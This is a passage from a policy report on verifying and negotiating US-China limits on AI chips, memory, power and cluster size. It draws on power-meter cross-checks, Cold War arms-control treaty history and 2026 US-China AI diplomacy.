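The comparison would also expose replica chips. If 3,000 of the 10,000 chips in the declared servers were replicas, the site would draw only about 7 megawatts at full load, though the owner could make up the difference with electric heaters. At the $56 per megawatt-hour reported for some Chinese regions, three megawatts of heating would cost about $1.5 million a year, far less than 3,000 chips are worth. An owner with extra chips could run all of them more slowly to keep the total at 10 megawatts.

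Inspectors could detect both tricks with a third measure, the work the chips do. Heaters can't run a test program, and chips running below full speed would take too long to finish their declared jobs. Baker and colleagues propose this last check as part of "compute accounting", in which inspectors assess whether declared jobs explain all the computing a site could have done. It is much more intrusive than reading a meter, because inspectors need to know what the jobs were.

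Governments can make these comparisons without capping every quantity they measure. The January 2026 rule already requires five specifications and caps two of them. A treaty could likewise require power readings for each site without capping power, which would keep most of the benefit of the cross-check without adding another limit to negotiate.

### How ready the methods are

Researchers differ widely in how optimistic they are about verifying AI agreements. Scher and colleagues call verification practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised and frontier development takes thousands of them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably verify many agreements even if they had to very soon, though most methods still need years of research. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification and expect that states could eventually be confident in them,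 but warn that the layers relying on chips and sensors can probably be evaded until research advances. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) is uncertain overall. Ansari is the most pessimistic about readiness, finding that the methods treaties need most are the least mature.

Part of the disagreement is over how much access to assume. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical inspection can often replace missing technology, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues initially gives inspectors continuing physical access to chips. Ansari mainly assesses the hardware mechanisms themselves. The papers also cover different tasks. Much of the immature technology is for checking what hardware does, whereas a composite cap limits what hardware a country has.

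| Method | What it would check | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Chip count, memory versions, wiring | Ready now, according to Ansari |
| Site power meters | Power, and the chip count indirectly | Ready now for rough checks, according to Ansari |
| Timing signals between chips and known servers | Chip location | About a year, according to Avellar and Grunewald |
| Limits on outside network equipment | Interconnect | Under two years, according to Scher and Thiergart |
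| Secure counters of operations on the chip | Computing done over time | 18 months to four years of development, then four more to spread, in estimates Ansari cites |

Methods for verifying a hardware cap are closer to being usable than the more pessimistic assessments suggest, though those for interconnect are the furthest behind. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory access and link traffic, but Nvidia designed them to find faults. Ansari considers these counters the weakest option against a determined opponent because software can access them.

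None of these methods finds undeclared data centres. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* calls secret data centres the most difficult challenge, and Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion. Satellites can usually spot a site of 10,000 H100-equivalents by its large cooling equipment. A site of 1,000 looks much like a hospital or an office building, and even a site of 10,000 to 100,000 might escape detection if its owner tries to hide it.

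Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating party will choose whichever route inspectors watch least well, so a verification system is roughly as strong as its weakest part. A secret site of 100,000 H100-equivalents would equal about 3.4% of the estimated Chinese fleet. Until inspectors can rule out such sites, measuring the declared fleet's memory to within 1% is of little use. Adding another ceiling can't solve this problem, because a hidden site would be missing from the declared total for every capped quantity.

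### Secrets in the declarations

Disclosing the arithmetic and memory specifications of chips already on sale reveals little, since manufacturers publish them. But if Nvidia or Huawei had to submit a new design before using it, the other side would learn what the company planned to sell. The design details needed to rule out hidden speed would be even more valuable to a rival, because they could help it copy the chip.

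Competitors can use site inventories to learn how much capacity a company has and where it is expanding, and an enemy can use them to choose which buildings to attack. Baker and colleagues consider lists of a country's assets less sensitive than records of how it uses them, which would include model weights and training code. They note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the same risk of attack. However, AI data centres also hold commercial customers' work, and some may serve both companies and the armed forces.

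More frequent power readings reveal more about a site's activity. A monthly total shows roughly how busy the site was, while readings every second could show when a training run began or failed. To verify a power ceiling, the parties could limit the meters to monthly totals, but they would lose detail that might help expose a false declaration.

Inspecting interconnect reveals the most about how a company works, because the layout of a cluster reflects how its engineers divide a model among chips. With Scher and Thiergart's network switch, inspectors don't need to see code, weights or data, but they still have to walk through the building and follow the cables. Any sensors they leave behind could also contain hidden spying equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides approve one simple, open design and take apart a random sample of the devices. This protects the inspected side,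 but the two sides then have to check the inspectors' equipment as well as the chips.

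## Simple ceilings against complex caps in negotiation

The main political argument for capping one hardware quantity instead of five is that each extra ceiling is another number two governments have to agree on. Cold War negotiating history only partly supports this argument.

### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling explained the appeal of simple numbers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked people to match a stranger's answer without communicating. When he told them to meet someone in New York but gave no place or time, most chose Grand Central Station and almost all chose noon. When they had to split $100 into two piles, 36 of 41 made the piles equal. When they had to name any sum of money, all but three chose a power of ten.

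Such an answer is a **focal point**, an outcome that each side expects the other to settle on because it stands out. It doesn't have to favour both sides equally. In another of Schelling's games, the two players won $3 and $2 respectively if both chose heads, and $2 and $3 if both chose tails. Of the 22 players who stood to win less from heads, 15 chose it anyway.

These were small, informal experiments, but Schelling argued that negotiators who can talk have a similar problem. Each would accept a range of outcomes rather than no deal, and each knows this about the other, so a party that concedes needs a recognisable place to stop. A negotiator who lowers a demand from 60% to 50% can hold there, but one who goes to 49% looks likely to keep conceding. Schelling noticed that long negotiations over complicated formulas often end in equal shares.

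A limit of zero stands out for the same reason. Schelling's example was poison gas, which the main European armies of the Second World War did not use against each other in battle. They could have allowed gas only in defence, or only against soldiers, but either rule would have raised far more questions about where the line was than a rule of no gas at all.

A five-part index has no comparable answer. If negotiators set the weights on the five hardware quantities in steps of 10%, they have 1,001 combinations to choose from, and only equal weights of 20% stand out. Equal weights might be easy to agree on, but there is no reason to expect them to be accurate.

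Separate ceilings do better, because negotiators can give each quantity its own equal, round number. They still have to choose five levels, and whether a number is round depends on the unit. For example, ten million H100-equivalents is about 158 billion in TPP, or 12.3 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

A negotiation can also have more than one focal point. Equal totals stand out, and so does letting each side keep what it already has. Because the American fleet has about 12 times the arithmetic capacity of the Chinese one, these two outcomes are far apart, and each government could present the one it prefers as the obvious choice.

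### The case for one number

With a single ceiling, the parties have to agree on only one definition, one level and one counting rule. But leaving a disputed matter out of the text doesn't settle it. The 1972 US-Soviet missile freeze set no limit on warheads, and both countries then added thousands. A ceiling on compute alone would postpone the argument about memory bandwidth, perhaps until one party had already built the fleet of chips that the other feared.

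More terms can even make agreement easier, because they give negotiators something to exchange. Under the compromise ceilings described earlier, a higher arithmetic ceiling would help only the United States, and a higher power ceiling would help only China. Raising both, by a million H100-equivalents and 2 gigawatts respectively, would increase the largest possible American fleet from 10 to 11 million H100-equivalents and the largest possible Chinese fleet from 6.5 to about 7.4 million. The danger is that negotiators keep raising ceilings to reach agreement until the ceilings restrict nobody.

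Supporters of simple limits also expect them to be easier to ratify, but US Senate votes give little sign that senators object to length. The Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds majority, and it approved the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which is about 500 words long, by 95 votes to 0. It also approved three much longer treaties: the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty by 93 to 5, the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) by 90 to 4, and START I by 93 to 6. New START had fewer ceilings than START I but passed by only 71 to 26. These votes leave out treaties that presidents expected to lose, such as SALT II, which never came to a vote.

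A breach of a simple limit should be easier to detect, especially if the limit is zero, because an inspector who finds one banned missile has found a violation. If some missiles are allowed, inspectors have to count them all. A national ceiling of 10 million H100-equivalents would also require a count, since nobody can tell 10 million chips from 11 million by looking. Inspectors would need chip inventories, from which they could also learn most of what they need to know about memory. A ban on clusters above a certain size would be closer to a zero limit, since a single oversized cluster would violate it.

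The last argument for simplicity is that companies have less influence over a limit without weights. American computer makers helped write the formula that US export rules used from 2006. The argument is strong against an index but weaker against separate ceilings, which have no weights either. Companies can also lobby over how to measure a single quantity. For example, the choice between TPP and 8-bit speed changes the number of Nvidia B300s that fit under a ceiling by almost half.

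### Five negotiations

If simplicity made agreement much easier, treaties with one limit should have taken less time to negotiate than treaties with many. Five negotiations give a rough test.

| Negotiation | Main limits | Time taken | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions, 1973–1989 | An equal troop ceiling for each alliance | 15 years | None | No treaty |
| INF Treaty, 1981–1987 | Zero missiles of medium range | 6 years | 17 articles, two protocols and a data memorandum | 2,692 missiles destroyed |
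| START I, 1982–1991 | Seven ceilings | 9 years | 19 articles, six protocols and annexes, several hundred pages in all | Both sides met the limits by 2001 |
| CFE Treaty, 1989–1990 | Five equipment ceilings for each alliance | 20 months | 23 articles and eight protocols | Over 50,000 weapons destroyed or converted by 1995 |
| Moscow Treaty, 2001–2002 | 1,700 to 2,200 warheads each | 6 months | Five articles | New START replaced it in 2011 |

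The force-reduction talks are the clearest case against relying on one number. NATO proposed that it and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact each keep no more than 700,000 ground troops in Central Europe. The Warsaw Pact accepted the principle of equal ceilings in 1978, but it had declared about 805,000 troops, and NATO's estimate was roughly 150,000 higher. To reach the ceiling, the Warsaw Pact would have had to withdraw about 105,000 troops by its own count and about 255,000 by NATO's. The two sides never agreed on the starting figures. Estimates of the Chinese AI fleet would cause a similar dispute, because the number of smuggled chips is uncertain.

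The CFE talks opened in Vienna a month after the troop talks ended there. Negotiators limited weapons, which are easier to count accurately than soldiers, and set the same five ceilings for each alliance: 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. Further limits applied to each country and to zones within Europe. The CFE Treaty was a composite cap, and the parties agreed on it in under two years.

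The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe did not prevent every form of substitution. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved tens of thousands of weapons east of the Ural Mountains, outside the treaty area. It also assigned some army equipment to naval units and argued that the ceilings didn't cover it. That dispute lasted until June 1991. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

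Politics had a lot to do with the speed of the CFE talks. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, had announced large unilateral troop and tank cuts in December 1988, and the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell during the talks. The Warsaw Pact was close to collapse by the time its members signed.

Politics also explains much of the INF Treaty. In 1981 President Reagan proposed that the United States cancel its planned medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own. Soviet negotiators rejected this "zero option". In 1982 the two chief negotiators privately worked out a compromise of 75 launchers each in Europe, which would have allowed 300 American warheads and 225 Soviet ones. Both governments turned it down. Gorbachev accepted zero in 1987, after American missiles had been deployed in Europe. The zero option was equally simple both times, so its simplicity can't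 explain why the Soviet answer changed.

A limit of zero may have made the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty easier to complete once both leaders wanted a deal. It left the two sides on equal terms, even though the Soviet Union had to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States. But negotiators still had to define the banned missiles, which were ground-launched and had ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. Similar missiles on ships and aircraft remained legal. The United States left the treaty in 2019 over a Russian missile that it said had flown further than 500 kilometres, while Russia said the missile's maximum range was 480 kilometres.

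The best comparison is between INF and START I. The same two governments resumed both sets of talks in March 1985 after a long break. INF's zero limit took another 33 months to negotiate, and START I's seven ceilings took 76. This supports the view that complexity causes delay, though not conclusively, because START I also covered more important weapons and became caught up in a dispute over American missile defence.

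The Moscow Treaty was negotiated quickly partly because it settled little. President Bush had already announced that the United States would cut to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, and the treaty adopted his range. It included no inspections and no rule for counting warheads, and its limit applied only on 31 December 2012, the day the treaty was due to expire. It depended on START I, a longer treaty whose inspections the two governments could still use until 2009. An American-Chinese agreement on AI hardware would have no earlier treaty to rely on.

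### What Washington and Beijing have discussed

The United States and China have not publicly begun negotiating any hardware limit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two countries' first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). President Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month, and the two countries agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). At the end of the visit, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he didn't want to share its lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

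Bessent described the agenda on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination on safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that neither China's account of the meeting nor Trump's opening remarks mentioned AI chips. The same day, Trump told other leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A day later, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting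 with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

Bessent later said the presidents had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI is "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments still have to decide which operations the rule covers and how much human participation is enough. They could agree on a one-sentence rule quickly because it left those questions open.

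None of the published statements from September or November proposes a shared limit on chips, memory, clusters or power. The United States has acted alone on hardware. Its rule on remote access to chips came out three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Trump has said he wants to sell China only older chips, and according to CNA, he suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might qualify in two or three years. He also wants more data centres in the United States, which would be hard to combine with a ceiling on the country's AI hardware.

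Beijing has held back from retaliating so far. On 24 November it extended its pause on export restrictions for several critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The US and Chinese governments had planned another AI dialogue for 27 November, but neither appears to have announced a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December.

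Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the US-China relationship allows. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he explains that the United States is ahead, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in the same article that even for the incident channel, each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. A hardware limit would need similar reporting rules for chips.

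Domestic politics makes progress less likely. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and Guo Shan of Hutong Research told CNA that Trump now has less room to deliver what he promises. She said divisions in his cabinet also leave Beijing unsure whom to talk to. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group expects the two sides to build trust by starting with something easier than AI or chips, such as farm trade.

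### A headline number with a technical annex

If the two governments decided to limit hardware, the main text of their agreement could set a simple ceiling, such as 10 million H100-equivalents per country. An annex would define that unit, add ceilings on memory, power and cluster size, and explain how to count the hardware.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues has headline numbers of this kind, though they apply to training runs. It would ban runs above 10²⁴ total operations and require approval for those above 10²². Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows what scale of training would be dangerous. A power of ten is easy to agree on when there is no exact answer, and the draft lets the parties change both thresholds later. It limits how many countries must approve a change, starting with the United States and China, to keep the process quick.

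The effect of a headline ceiling would depend largely on what the annex counts. For example, the Institute for Progress forecast that nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, The Straits Times reports. If rented chips made up a third of a country's total and the annex did not count them, the country could use 15 million H100-equivalents under a ceiling of 10 million.

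Annexes also take time to negotiate. American and Soviet leaders agreed on the main numbers for SALT II at Vladivostok in November 1974 but did not sign the treaty until June 1979. They settled START I's ceilings of 1,600 delivery vehicles and 6,000 warheads at Reykjavik in October 1986 and signed in July 1991. Each gap lasted more than four and a half years, long enough for at least two new generations of AI chips.

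The parties could make the headline binding at once and set a deadline for the annex. But a party that was gaining from substitution would have a reason to stall until the deadline. A temporary ban on installing new accelerators would remove that advantage, be as clear as any zero limit, and put pressure on both sides to finish the annex. American companies would probably fight it hard, because they are adding far more hardware than Chinese ones.

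### An agreed trigger for more ceilings

The parties could instead cap only arithmetic at first and agree on what would trigger another ceiling. They would declare all five quantities every year. For example, if a fleet's memory bandwidth per H100-equivalent rose 20% above its starting level, a bandwidth ceiling would take effect.

That trigger would mostly affect China, although it sounds neutral. The Chinese fleet has about 5.4 terabytes per second for each H100-equivalent, and Huawei's planned Ascend 960 has 9.5. Adding about 1.1 million of those chips would activate the trigger. The American ratio is lower and would fall further as companies installed Nvidia's Rubin chips.

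A trigger based on total bandwidth would apply more evenly to the two countries. Suppose the trigger were 40 million terabytes per second for each country, and the arithmetic ceiling were 10 million H100-equivalents. An American fleet at the arithmetic ceiling, made up only of H200s, would exceed the trigger with 48 million terabytes per second. China, with its present mix of chips, would exceed it at about 7.3 million H100-equivalents. Either government could avoid the second ceiling by not building the kind of fleet that worried the other.

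The London naval treaty of 1936 is a precedent for limits that change automatically. It limited battleship guns to 14 inches, but allowed 16 inches if any country that had signed the 1922 Washington treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937. Japan did not accept it, and the United States gave its next battleships 16-inch guns. The treaty's members had little reason to resist this trigger because it loosened a limit, but whichever party is about to set off a trigger that tightens one will oppose it. An AI hardware treaty should therefore state the tighter ceiling in advance instead of requiring another negotiation.

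Members of the 1987 Montreral Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, can tighten limits on chemicals already covered without each country ratifying the change, but they need a formal amendment to add a new chemical. An AI treaty could make later changes easier by listing all five hardware quantities from the start, even if it capped only arithmetic at first. A joint commission could then activate a ceiling on memory bandwidth under powers the Senate had already approved, which might take months instead of years.
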